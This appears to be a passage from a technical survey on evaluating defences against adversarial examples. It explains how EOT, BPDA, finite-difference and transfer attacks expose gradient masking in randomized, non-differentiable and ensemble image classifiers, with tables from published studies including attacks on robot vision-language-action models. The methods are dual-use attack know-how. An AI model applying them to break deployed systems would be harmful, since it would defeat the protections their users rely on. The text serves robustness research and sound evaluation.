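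The one-pixel example used earlier to estimate sampling error shows how this happens. An average over 21 draws has the right sign about 68% of the time, so in an image made up of such pixels, the attack moves about a third of them the wrong way. If it reuses the same 21 draws, it makes the same mistakes at every step. These moves still raise the loss on the 21 arrangements, so the attack appears to work until the model draws a new arrangement. With 21 fresh draws at each of 101 steps, the mistakes differ from step to step, and well over 99% of the pixels move the right way in most steps.

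Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, measured a similar effect without randomness. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image, and the usual score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. The team attacked the Deeplab v2 network with the image at one size, then tested the altered image at other sizes. The table gives the percentage of its normal score that the network kept, with changes to the image bounded by 8 on the 0–255 scale.

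| Size used in the attack | Tested at 50% | Tested at 75% | Tested at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| 75% | 92.0% | 17.9% | 79.0% |
| 100% | 96.9% | 89.9% | 15.5% |
| All three | 20.0% | 20.4% | 16.8% |

An attack made for one size did little damage at the others, but an attack made for all three was almost as strong at each size as one made for that size alone. Arnab and colleagues concluded that an attacker could defeat random resizing by attacking several sizes at once.

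The attack on random resizing therefore had to cover many arrangements, but it didn't have to average over them within a step. Gao and colleagues broke the same defence using one new random arrangement per step. The 32.8% figure mostly reflected a weak attack, which used a single gradient step and a fixed set of arrangements.

The third case was a group of five input transformations, the strongest of which had kept more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet in the designers' tests. The designers had called the attacker's lack of access to the random values "particularly crucial in developing strong defenses". Two of the transformations, reducing the number of colour levels and compressing the image, are not random, and Athalye and colleagues broke them with BPDA alone. They broke random cropping and rescaling with only EOT.

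The remaining two were random and non-differentiable, so the attack used both EOT and BPDA. Its success shows that keeping the random values secret did not protect the model. It cannot show how much of the original robustness came from noise and how much from missing gradients. Separating these effects would require running BPDA with one fresh random draw per step and the same total number of gradient computations as the combined attack.

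### Random transformations in segmentation

Arnab and colleagues also tested four random transformations of the input:

- compression as a JPEG, with a quality between 50% and 100%;
- blurring of random strength;
- random changes to each pixel's colour;
- conversion to grey with random weights for red, green and blue.

They first computed adversarial examples on the network without any transformation, using a targeted attack that took ten steps of size 1 at a bound of 8. The network did much better when they transformed those images first, especially with compression and blurring. The transformations looked like an effective defence, and they changed the score on unaltered images by no more than about 2%.

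The team then averaged the gradient over ten random transformations before each step and treated compression as the identity function in the backward pass. The colour changes and the grey conversion now gave no extra robustness, and compression and blurring gave only a little.

This result refutes the claim of strong protection, but it provides little evidence about noisy gradients. In the original test, the attacker never computed a gradient through the transformation, so the EOT attack changed both what the attacker knew and how many gradients the attack used. The small advantage that remained for compression and blurring is also hard to interpret, because the attack may have been too short. With ten steps of size 1 and a bound of 8, a pixel can finish at the edge of the bound only if at most one step goes the wrong way.

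The study also found that images built to survive compression or blurring did poorly against a network that changed the colours or converted the image to grey. An EOT attack that averages over the wrong distribution can therefore fail even though adversarial examples exist, which can mislead an evaluator.

### When EOT adds nothing

The argument that a failed EOT attack rules out masking runs as follows:

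1. If the defence masks its gradients, EOT will lower its accuracy.
2. EOT does not lower its accuracy.
3. Therefore the defence does not mask its gradients.

The argument is valid, but its first premise is false. On the noisy staircase described earlier, every draw has a slope of zero, so PGD and EOT both stay where they started and give the same accuracy. The masking is complete, yet EOT cannot reveal it. Even when randomness is the only problem, EOT needs enough draws and steps for its result to differ from PGD's.

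This argument has often been about randomized networks trained on adversarial examples. One of them, Adv-BNN, is a Bayesian neural network, so it has a probability distribution for each weight and draws new weights for every prediction. Kim describes an attack on Adv-BNN that Zimmermann proposed in a 2019 comment. The attack uses EOT with random weights instead of random transformations.

Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Learn2Perturb*, ran such an attack with 80 draws per step on Adv-BNN, Parametric Noise Injection and their own defence. Learn2Perturb adds noise after each convolution layer and learns the noise strength during training. The table compares the EOT results with theirs for plain PGD on an 18-layer network. The comparison is approximate because they do not state which network they used for EOT.

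| Defence (CIFAR-10) | PGD | EOT, 80 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric Noise Injection | 49.4% | 48.7% |
| Adv-BNN | 53.6% | 51.2% |
| Learn2Perturb | 56.1% | 53.3% |

Jeddi and colleagues concluded that none of these methods suffers from obfuscated gradients. The small drops in accuracy suggest that noise in the gradients did not weaken this kind of attack much. But their PGD attack took only seven steps, and if the EOT attack did the same, both may have stopped too early. Accuracy would then be similar under both attacks for a reason unrelated to gradient quality.

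The result for Parametric Noise Injection also conflicts with that of Popovic and colleagues, whose noisy network did worse under EOT than a network without noise. They used different images and a different bound, so both measurements may be correct. A small gap on one network therefore does not show that the same design will do well under EOT on other networks.

### A smoothing defence with several other tests

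*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gives more support for the claim that its defence does not mask gradients. The network converts an image into a list of features, adds random noise to them, and classifies the result. It repeats the last two stages 100 times and returns the most common answer. On CIFAR-10 it can also withhold an answer if the most common one gets fewer than 33 of the 100 votes, in which case accuracy is measured only on the images it classifies. The team attacked the network with 100 steps of PGD, averaging up to 100 gradients per step.

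| Gradients per step | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, with refusals | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% | 65.7% | 29.2% | 47.8% |
| 10 | 54.4% | 66.6% | 30.2% | 54.0% |
| 50 | 54.6% | 66.8% | 30.0% | 54.0% |
| 100 | 54.6% | 67.1% | 30.1% | 54.0% |

Averaging did not help the attack in any column. Addepalli and colleagues took this to mean that the ordinary gradients were reliable. They also tried ten times as many steps and ten random restarts, each of which lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Attacks that did not use the model's gradients were weaker than the gradient attacks. A query attack left 70.4% accuracy, and two transfer attacks left about 76%.

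The extra steps and restarts are useful evidence that the attack had converged. The query attack is less convincing, because noise probably weakened it. Against a similar adversarially trained network without randomness, it left 55.5% accuracy, close to the 53.9% PGD left. Against the random network, it left 70.4%, about 16 points more than PGD did. If noise weakens query attacks this much, an evaluator can't treat their failure as independent evidence of robustness.

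The transfer attacks provide even less evidence. The team computed them on an ordinary network without adversarial training, and they lowered the model's accuracy by less than two percentage points from 77.7% on unaltered images. They were almost as ineffective against the adversarially trained network without randomness, so they would probably have failed whether or not the defence masked its gradients.

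Switching off the noise gives a more useful comparison. Under the paper's main set of six attacks, the CIFAR-10 network had 50.6% accuracy without noise and 51.0% with it. On CIFAR-100, both figures were 25.6%. Noise therefore contributed almost none of the measured robustness when the model had to make a prediction, which explains why EOT had nothing to remove. Nearly all of the robustness came from adversarial training, and any gradient masking caused by that training would affect both PGD and EOT.

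The columns with refusals show a different problem. On CIFAR-100, averaging made the attack six points worse, although it gave a better estimate of the gradient of the expected loss. The attack raised that loss, but the score also depended on whether the model answered. Addepalli and colleagues found that attacks designed to widen the gap between the highest-scoring wrong class and the correct one were much better at measuring accuracy with refusals. The six attacks, which included three of this type, reduced this accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 56.2%. Using 100 gradients per step instead of one had raised it from 65.7% to 67.1%.

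### Averaging over a model with no randomness

*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) applies EOT to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot arm. The equivalent of robust accuracy here is the share of simulated tasks that the robot still completes while an attacker alters the images.

One of the models, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 96.5% of tasks without an attack. At a bound of 8/255, it completed 83.5% under a single gradient step and 18.2% under ten steps of PGD. To test whether gradient masking explained this gap, the team averaged the gradient over two copies of each image, each with a random shift of up to two pixels and a small random change in brightness. They declared masking "refuted".

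The paper describes no randomness in OpenVLA-OFT, which processes each image in a single pass; the attacker added the random shifts. A model without randomness has no stochastic gradients, so EOT could not have found any. Averaging over shifted copies can still smooth a jagged loss, as it did when Pintor and colleagues broke a non-random classifier, but they used 2,000 copies per step, and two copies smooth the loss very little.

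The results also contradict part of the paper's explanation. The text says that EOT narrowed the gap between the single-step attack and PGD to four points or less on three of the four groups of tasks. The published success rates give much larger gaps:

| Group of tasks | Gap without EOT | Gap with EOT | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 59.3 points | 57.3 points | 40.0% | 40.7% |
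| Spatial | 76.7 points | 74.7 points | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| Goal | 80.0 points | 84.0 points | 11.3% | 10.0% |
| Long | 45.4 points | 78.7 points | 11.3% | 7.3% |

EOT changed each attack's result by no more than four points on three groups. The large change on the long tasks came mainly from one unusual run of the single-step attack without EOT. The gap that the test was meant to explain remained.

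Trinh and colleagues also ran a query attack, and the robot still completed 95.5% of tasks. But they allowed the attack only 100 queries, compared with 5,000 in AutoAttack's standard version, and an attack with so few queries will fail against almost any model.

Other results in the paper are more informative. Ten steps of PGD made the robot fail most of its tasks, so the gradients were useful to an iterative attack. But the single-step attack showed a classic symptom of masking, because quadrupling the bound did not make it stronger. The robot completed 83.8% of tasks at a bound of 4/255, 83.5% at 8/255 and 84.5% at 16/255.

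Trinh and colleagues suggest that a curved loss surface, rather than gradient masking, explains the gap. But Tramèr and colleagues used the term "gradient masking" for an Inception network whose loss curved so sharply that single-step attacks worked poorly. By that definition, OpenVLA-OFT may well mask its gradients against single-step attacks while leaving them useful to PGD. The EOT test doesn't help decide between these descriptions.

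### Three errors an attack can make

An EOT attack on a weak defence can fail because it uses too few samples, because the backward pass gives it the wrong gradients, or because its objective does not track misclassification. More samples reduce only the sampling error. If $g_i$ is the gradient that the software computes for draw i, and $\bar L$ is the expected loss, the error in the attack's averaged gradient is

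$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i-\nabla\bar L=\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i-\mathbb{E}[g]\right)+\left(\mathbb{E}[g]-\nabla\bar L\right).$$

The first bracket is the sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The second is the error in the backward pass, which does not depend on the number of draws.

Extra draws can weaken the attack when the backward pass is wrong. Suppose the true slope at a pixel is +0.1, but a poor substitute for one component makes the computed slopes average −0.1, with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw gives the right sign 46% of the time, but averaging 100 draws gives it only 16% of the time, and averaging 1,000 gives it less than 0.1% of the time. An evaluator who sees the attack get no better as m grows might conclude that the defence is robust, when the extra draws are only making the attack follow the wrong direction more consistently.

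An attack with perfect gradients can still optimize the wrong objective, for example by raising the loss on draws where the model is already wrong. Jeddi and colleagues' results include another example. They used an attack that looks for the smallest change that puts a wrong class ahead of the correct one by a chosen margin. With a margin of 0, Learn2Perturb kept 83.6% accuracy, because an image that only just crosses the decision boundary often crosses back on the next draw. Raising the margin to 5 cut its accuracy to 34.8%, and cut that of Parametric Noise Injection from 66.9% to 0.8%. This attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change, so the figures are not comparable with those for PGD, but they show how much the choice of objective matters against a random model.

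Each error calls for its own check:

| Error | Check |
|---|---|
| Too few samples | Increase m, and compare with PGD given the same number of gradients |
| Wrong gradients | Move the image a short way along the computed gradient and measure whether the average loss rises over many fresh draws |
| Wrong objective | Record how often the model misclassifies the image as the loss rises |

Suppose the average loss climbs from 2 to 6 during an attack while the misclassification rate stays at 40% of draws. The attack is optimizing successfully but has the wrong objective. If the loss doesn't rise at all, the evaluator should first check the gradients or the number of samples.

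A defence can also cause more than one of these errors, so testing the remedies separately can be misleading. If a defence is both very noisy and non-differentiable, averaging alone may fail because the gradients are still zero, and BPDA alone may fail because the gradients are still too noisy. Using both together might reduce accuracy to 0%.

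## Masking that does not come from randomness

Averaging over random draws removes noise from the gradient but leaves any error that all the draws share. In the earlier example of a slope with a consistent error, averaging a hundred draws instead of using one cut the chance of a correct sign from 46% to 16%. The attacker therefore has to find the source of the error and compute the gradient another way.

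### Recovering a slope that rounding hides

On the noisy staircase, every draw has a slope of zero, so the average is zero even though the expected loss rises with slope 1. Rounding can also point an attack in the wrong direction. Suppose the loss is

$$L(x)=\frac{2\lfloor 10x\rfloor}{10}-x,$$

and the defence adds a random s between 0 and 0.1 to the pixel, with all values equally likely. Between jumps the loss falls with slope −1, but it jumps up by 0.2 every time x rises by 0.1. Over longer distances it therefore rises with slope 1. EOT gets −1 on every draw and lowers x, when the attacker should raise it.

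For a loss with jumps, the slope of the average has two parts:

$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\mathbb{E}[L(x+s)]=\mathbb{E}[L'(x+s)]+\sum_j J_j\,p(c_j-x).$$

Here $J_j$ is the height of the jump at position $c_j$, and $p$ is the probability density of the noise. In the example, the first part is −1 and the second is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which add up to the correct slope of 1. Backpropagation computes only the first part, because it uses the slope at each point, which doesn't include the change in value across a jump.

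An attacker can recover both parts by comparing the model's outputs. For Gaussian noise, *Provably Robust Blackbox Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a formula that uses only values of the function:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}[L(x+\sigma g)]=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}[L(x+\sigma g)\,g],$$

where g is a vector of independent standard normal values and σ is the noise level. If the loss tends to be higher when a pixel's noise is positive, the product is positive on average and the attacker raises that pixel. Subtracting the loss at the opposite point leaves the average unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy:

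$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L(x+\sigma g)-L(x-\sigma g)}{2\sigma}\,g\right].$$

An attacker can estimate the slope of the original staircase at x = 0.55 with σ = 0.05. If g = 0.5, the attacker compares the losses at 0.575 and 0.525. Both are 0.5, so the estimate is zero. If g = 1.2, the two points are 0.61 and 0.49, with losses of 0.6 and 0.4, and the estimate is 0.2 × 1.2 / 0.1 = 2.4. About 68% of draws give zero, and nearly all the others give a value between 2 and 6. The average over all draws is 0.99, close to the true long-range slope of 1.

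The noise has to be large enough to reach the jumps. *Prior Convictions* (2018) notes that in the simpler method of changing one input at a time, a smaller change gives a more accurate slope but a less reliable estimate, because of limited numerical precision and noise. On a staircase, a small change can also miss the jumps. Moving x by 0.01 either way from 0.55 gives a difference of zero, while moving it by 0.1 gives the correct slope.

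Comparing outputs takes many more evaluations for a whole image, because every pixel changes at once and the attacker sees only the combined effect. In a linear model with 3,072 equally weighted inputs, the noise in each estimated slope is about 55 times the slope. An attacker would need about 3,000 pairs of evaluations to have an 84% chance of getting the sign of a given pixel's slope right. Backpropagation would give every slope exactly in one backward pass.

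In *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, a survey of language models that run on local hardware, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) write that attackers can easily get past the zero gradients of rounding with EOT. This is true only if the attacker averages differences in the loss or uses a smooth substitute for rounding in the backward pass. Rounding the values that pass between layers flattens the loss as the input changes, but rounding the weights does not, because they stay constant during an attack.

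### The k-winners-take-all defence

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, built a network full of such jumps. They replaced ReLU, the function most networks use to set negative values in each layer to zero, with k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. If k is 1 and a layer produces 3.00 and 2.99, it passes on 3.00 and 0. If a tiny change to the image then raises the second value to 3.01, the layer passes on 0 and 3.01, and the later layers receive a very different input.

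The defence has no randomness at test time. Xiao and colleagues plotted the loss at 2,500 points around a test image and found a very jagged surface. They judged the gradient there "hardly useful" to an attacker, and explained the network's robustness this way. But a jagged surface shows only that gradient steps work badly, and there may still be many adversarial examples within the bound.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* re-examined two of these networks on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8/255. One had ordinary training and a claimed robust accuracy of 13.1%, and the other had adversarial training and a claimed 50.0%. The team first increased PGD from 40 steps to 400. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. Even when they plotted the loss for changes to an image of at most 0.1%, it stayed almost constant over a short distance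 and then jumped to a new level. The gradient on each plateau therefore gave no information about the next jump.

Their final attack estimated the average local gradient at each step from 20,000 copies of the image, each with random noise of standard deviation 8/255. After 100 steps, or about two million noisy copies per image, accuracy was 0% for the first network and 0.16% for the second. In the linear example, 20,000 evaluations, taken as 10,000 pairs, give the correct sign of a pixel's gradient about 96% of the time.

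Adversarial training alone usually gives a network some robustness, so the k-winners-take-all function had made the network less robust. The team suggest this happened because a network does not learn to resist adversarial examples if the attack used in training fails to find them.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* is inconsistent about how the final attack worked. The text proposes querying the model and estimating gradients from finite differences, but the printed formula averages the loss gradients at the noisy points. If the loss has jumps, the two methods give different results, because averaging gradients omits the effect of the jumps. The formula may be a misprint, since it also divides by the noise level, which makes sense for differences but not for gradients. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, describes the attack as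 using finite differences.

The tutorial demonstrates the attack on only five images. Ordinary PGD from one library left all five correctly classified. A second implementation left three correctly classified, probably because it returned the best point it had found instead of the last one. Averaging over 300 samples per step left one. Half of the improvement came before any averaging, which is a reason to fix the basic attack first.

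Gao and colleagues also broke discontinuous activations of this kind on 98.4% of images with 40,000 plain PGD steps. The gradients may have carried some useful information, but an attack that visits 40,000 points on a jagged surface also has many chances to find an adversarial example by luck.

### Combining randomness with missing gradients on purpose

Once attackers had both BPDA and EOT, some defenders looked for a component that would defeat the two together. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, listed four properties for a function g that processes the image before classification:

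- g does not change the classifier's predictions on ordinary images.
- The output of g is far from its input.
- g is random.
- g is non-differentiable.

The first three were meant to defeat BPDA and the fourth to defeat EOT, which needs gradients it can average. Qiu and colleagues combined a compression step with random resizing and padding, or with a random distortion that drops and moves pixels. They report that an attack combining BPDA and EOT succeeded less than 7% of the time, even after 10,000 rounds.

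The argument about EOT is correct for averaged gradients, but an attacker can also average differences in the output, which don't require g to be differentiable. The argument about BPDA assumes that the attacker substitutes the identity function for all of g, but an attacker could substitute it for the compression alone. Qiu and colleagues also tested only targeted attacks, which are harder than attacks that accept any wrong label. Their result therefore shows that one form of BPDA combined with EOT failed, not that the model was robust.

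Sometimes the attacker can simply leave out the component that spoils the gradient. One defence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* ended with the operation

$$g(y)=\log(\exp(y)),$$

which mathematically returns y. On a computer, however, it can make the gradient unstable. If y is −200, for example, exp(y) is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to store, so the computer rounds it to zero and the logarithm becomes minus infinity. Removing this operation was enough to break the defence.

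### A smooth front end that defeats EOT

The components so far were non-differentiable or numerically faulty, and an evaluator could find them by reading the code. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, produced severe masking with an ordinary, fully differentiable network. They placed a small denoising network, which they call a front end, before an existing classifier. The front end computes a correction and adds it to the image, so the gradient also has a direct path around the correction. They kept the classifier's weights fixed and adversarially trained the front end for at most one pass through the data, at a learning rate of about one millionth.

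The front end hardly changed the images or the accuracy without an attack. Boytsov and colleagues then tested single models, as well as ensembles that picked one of three models at random for each prediction or gradient. The classifiers in this table had ordinary training on CIFAR-10, and the bound was 8/255.

| Model (ResNet-18) | No attack | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, no front end | 91% | 0% | 1% |
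| Single, with front end | 91% | 88% | 1% |
| Random ensemble, no front ends | 92% | 2% | 76% |
| Random ensemble, with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% |

PGD here took 50 steps from each of five starting points and did no averaging. It failed on every model with a front end, random or not. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, failed whenever the model was random, with or without a front end. Combining a front end with randomness therefore resisted both attacks, although neither part made the model robust. A version of BPDA that ignored the front end in the backward pass reduced accuracy to 0% for the single model and 3% for the ensemble.

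Boytsov and colleagues also put front ends before classifiers that already had some adversarial training. They attacked random ensembles of three such models with AutoAttack's version for random models, which uses Auto-PGD with 20 EOT samples, and then with Square Attack. For comparison, they ran a transfer attack, in which they computed adversarial examples on the classifiers without their front ends and gave them to the complete model. All the attacks used a bound of 8/255.

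| Bound used in training | No attack | Auto-PGD with EOT, then Square Attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.8% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

The test used 500 images, which gives 99% confidence intervals of ±2.5 points for the 90.8% and ±3.6 points for the 18.2%, so sampling error cannot explain the gap. The 18.2% is only an upper bound.

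The two attacks also rank the models in opposite orders. The model trained at 2/255 appears to be the most robust of the three under Auto-PGD with EOT and Square Attack, but the transfer attack shows that it is the least robust. An evaluator who used only the first attack would choose this model.

The attack failed even though it took enough samples. Twenty draws from three equally likely models include all three 99.9% of the time, so the attack nearly always had a gradient from every model. Adding a query attack, the usual safeguard against masking, helped little. Square Attack exposed the problem on a single model trained at 2/255, reducing accuracy from 92.4% to 41.0%, but on the ensemble it reduced accuracy only from 92.4% to 90.8%.

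### The control ensembles

Boytsov and colleagues used ensembles without front ends to check whether AutoAttack was poor at attacking random ensembles. Their first controls were the ordinary ensembles in the ResNet-18 table, whose accuracy plain PGD reduced to 2% without averaging. This surprised them because each gradient came from a randomly chosen model. The three models had the same architecture, and one adversarial example usually fooled all of them.

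They then built a harder control from three adversarially trained models with different architectures, again without front ends. The table compares PGD on the individual models with attacks on the random ensemble.

| Bound used in training | PGD on each model, average | PGD on the ensemble | AutoAttack with EOT on the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 30% | 64% | 29% |
| 4/255 | 47% | 67% | 42% |
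| 8/255 | 52% | 64% | 47% |

Choosing a model at random made these ensembles appear up to 34 points more robust to plain PGD than their members. AutoAttack with EOT removed that advantage and reduced the ensembles' accuracy to slightly below their members' average. EOT therefore worked well when the random choice of model was the only obstacle, but failed when each model also had a front end that masked its gradients.

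Several other results suggested masking. The accuracy of the front-end models fell slowly as the bound grew and did not reach zero even when the attack could change every pixel by its full range. A version of PGD that estimated gradients from finite differences reduced the accuracy of the single ResNet-18 with a front end to 5%, while ordinary PGD left it at 88%. On three adversarially trained networks without front ends, the finite-difference version was 9 to 13 points weaker than ordinary PGD, as expected when the gradients are sound.

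Boytsov and colleagues learned much less from inspecting the gradients. Over 50 steps of PGD, they found no infinite or undefined values. Only 10–30% of the gradient values were smaller than 0.01 in absolute value, and 99% were below 2,000. The models with front ends had more extreme values, but they showed no numerical failure. The researchers attribute the masking to the front end but don't explain how it arises there.

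A one-pixel example shows how a smooth function can leave an image nearly unchanged and still ruin the gradient. Let the front end be

$$f(x)=x+0.001\,\sin(5000x).$$

It never changes the pixel by more than 0.001, about a quarter of one level on the 0–255 scale. But its slope is

$$f'(x)=1+5\cos(5000x),$$

which varies between −4 and 6 and is negative at about 44% of positions. If the loss rises with f(x), PGD often moves the wrong way. EOT repeats the error, because drawing a different classifier behind this front end does not change the slope of the front end at that point.

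Comparing f at points 0.01 either side of x gives a slope between 0.9 and 1.1. Replacing f with the identity function in the backward pass gives a slope of exactly 1. The example is consistent with the success of finite differences and BPDA against the real front ends, but does not prove that they work in the same way.

A random defence can therefore pass a careful EOT evaluation because of a component that looks harmless. Boytsov and colleagues note that AutoAttack gives only an easily missed warning when users run its standard version on a random model. Their ensembles of ordinary classifiers with front ends would have compared well with the best models then on RobustBench, which does not accept random models. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, the best ensemble kept 54% accuracy under AutoAttack with EOT and Square Attack, compared with 42.7% for the best leaderboard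 model under standard AutoAttack. BPDA reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 3%.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

Boytsov and colleagues built their models to document the masking. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) presented the multi-resolution classifier discussed earlier as robust, but that classifier also combined randomness with another source of masking. Besides using noisy copies of the image, it combines predictions from several layers of the network with a rule called CrossMax.

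CrossMax first adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class dominates. For each class, it then takes a ranked score across the layers, such as the median, instead of the mean. Using a ranked score can mislead a gradient attack without any randomness. Suppose three layers give the correct class adjusted scores of 1, 2 and 5. The median is 2, so a small change to either of the other scores has no effect, and the gradient passes only through the layer that gave 2. Once the attack pushes that score below 1, a different layer supplies the median and the gradient changes abruptly. With a mean, the gradient would pass through all three layers from the start.

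As Zhang and colleagues strengthened their attack in steps, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 61.8% under AutoAttack to 54.0%, 32.6%, 27.5% and then 11.3%. Their changes included removing CrossMax from the gradient computation and averaging over the randomness with EOT. No single step accounted for more than 21.4 of the 50.5 points lost, so EOT was only part of the successful attack. The size of each drop also depends on the order of the changes. For example, averaging may help little until CrossMax stops distorting the gradients.

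Increasing the number of EOT samples beyond 100 did not consistently improve the attack, so sampling error was probably no longer limiting it. The earlier loss plots with fixed random values and the 60% pass rate on the unit test also suggest that noise was not the only problem.

### The error in the first evaluation, and the reply

Zhang and colleagues published the first version of their evaluation as *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), and its attack exceeded the perturbation bound. Fort reports in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) that he found the error when he tried to reproduce the results. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, and each round could add another 8/255 to the perturbation.

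Fort measured a maximum change of 8/255 after one round, about 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. Twenty rounds could allow a change of 160/255, enough to turn any picture grey. The example Fort shows reached about 83/255. Zhang confirmed the error by email on 10 December 2024, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, apologised publicly two days later.

According to Fort, the invalid attack had reduced accuracy to nearly zero. The corrected attack reduced it to 11.3%, so the defence still lost most of the robustness that AutoAttack had measured.

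Fort argues that the defence is more robust than the first evaluation suggested. He objects that Zhang and colleagues attacked a simple demonstration model from a public notebook. He tested a stronger ensemble, which used all 54 layers of a ResNet-152 network, and reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under attacks that stayed within the bound. This does not conflict with the 11.3% figure, which comes from a different model and dataset. Fort's note does not give the number of images or the attack settings, and a stronger attack might reduce the accuracy he reports.

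Fort also questions the bound itself. A perturbation of 8/255 is supposed to leave the correct answer unchanged, but he found that some successful attacks on the strong ensemble also changed what people saw. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of possible classes. Most people called an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain, as the model did. If the picture now looks like another class, it seems unfair to count the model's answer as a mistake.

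Two images from a lecture are weak evidence of how often this happens. Fort chose the examples and the possible answers, and he does not report what people said about the unaltered pictures. For this effect to explain the fall from 61.8% to 11.3%, the attack would have to change the true class of about half of the CIFAR-10 test images. That seems unlikely, since the best model on RobustBench when Boytsov and colleagues wrote kept 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same perturbation limit. However, that figure is also only an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy.

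## Randomized ensembles: when the expected loss is the wrong target

A randomized ensemble draws one of several models for each prediction. With only two or three models, an attacker can compute the gradient of the expected loss exactly by averaging over all of them instead of sampling. The attack can still miss adversarial examples, because a higher expected loss does not always mean more mistakes.

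If the defence draws model i with probability $\alpha_i$, the attacker wants to raise the expected error, which is the share of draws that give a wrong answer:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathbb{1}\left[f_i(x+\delta)\neq y\right].$$

Here δ is the change to the image, and 𝟙 equals 1 when model i is wrong and 0 when it is right. Because the sum changes only in jumps, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so attackers raise the expected loss instead. For a single linear classifier with two classes, this substitution is harmless because the loss rises exactly when the margin falls. With several models, an attack can raise the expected loss by bringing every model closer to a mistake without making any of them wrong.

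### Two linear classifiers

Suppose a defence chooses with equal probability between two linear classifiers of a two-pixel image. The first has weights (1, 0), so its score depends only on the first pixel, and the second has weights (0, 1). Both classify the original image correctly with a margin of 0.8. The attacker may move the image by a straight-line (ℓ2) distance of at most 1.

The two gradients are equally large, so their average points equally along both pixels and the attack ends at (−0.707, −0.707). Each margin falls by 0.707 and stays just above zero, so the attack fools neither classifier. A step of (−1, 0) would have fooled the first one and halved the accuracy. No step of the same length can do better, because fooling both requires a distance of at least 1.13.

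| Change to the image | Margins | Expected error | Expected loss | Expected loss, scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0% | 0.371 | 0.0003 |
| (−0.707, −0.707) | 0.093 and 0.093 | 0% | 0.648 | 0.333 |
| (−1, 0) | −0.2 and 0.8 | 50% | 0.585 | 1.064 |

More steps would not help, because (−0.707, −0.707) has the highest expected loss of any point within the bound. An attack that maximizes expected loss perfectly returns an image that both classifiers classify correctly.

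The last column multiplies both classifiers' scores by ten, which makes them more confident but changes none of their predictions. The useful step now has the higher expected loss. An attack that starts from the original image still goes to (−0.707, −0.707), because the two gradients stay equal all the way there. A random start makes the gradients unequal, and the attack then moves towards fooling whichever classifier is closer to a mistake. The same two decision boundaries can therefore defeat an attack in different ways, depending on how confident the classifiers are.

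Gradients can also cancel completely. Suppose an image has one pixel, which the attacker can change by any δ between −2 and 2. One classifier has the margin 1 + δ and the other 1 − δ. Lowering the pixel by more than 1 fools the first, and raising it by more than 1 fools the second. At δ = 0 the two gradients are equal and opposite, so their average is zero and PGD starting there never moves.

In this case the expected loss is a good guide, since it rises from 0.313 at the start to 0.681 at δ = 2. The attack fails because it starts at the lowest point of the loss. At δ = 0.1, the averaged gradient is about +0.02, and following its sign from there fools the second classifier.

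### The theorems on auxiliary classifiers and inconsistency

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, proved two results about PGD on the expected loss. Both concern ensembles of linear classifiers with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. If $w_i$ holds the weights of classifier i, the gradient is

$$-y\sum_i \alpha_i\lambda_i w_i,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the probability that classifier i gives to the wrong class. A single linear classifier with weights $\sum_i \alpha_i\lambda_i w_i$ would have a gradient in the same direction. The first theorem states that each step of PGD on the expected loss is identical to a step of ordinary PGD on such an "auxiliary classifier". The probabilities $\lambda_i$ change as the image moves, so each step may have a different auxiliary classifier. In the two-pixel example its weights are proportional to (1, 1),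 and the defence contains no such classifier.

The second theorem states that PGD on the expected loss is inconsistent. An attack is consistent if it finds a change within the bound that lowers the expected accuracy whenever one exists and all the models classify the original image correctly. It does not have to find the best such change. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove the theorem using a pair of classifiers with opposite weights.

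Their proof assumes that the attack starts where both classifiers give the same score, as they do on the original image. A random start would almost always avoid this point. The two-pixel example supports the theorem without that assumption, because small steps from any start eventually lead to (−0.707, −0.707). Neither example shows how often the problem affects neural networks, which are not linear.

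### Why defenders draw a model at random

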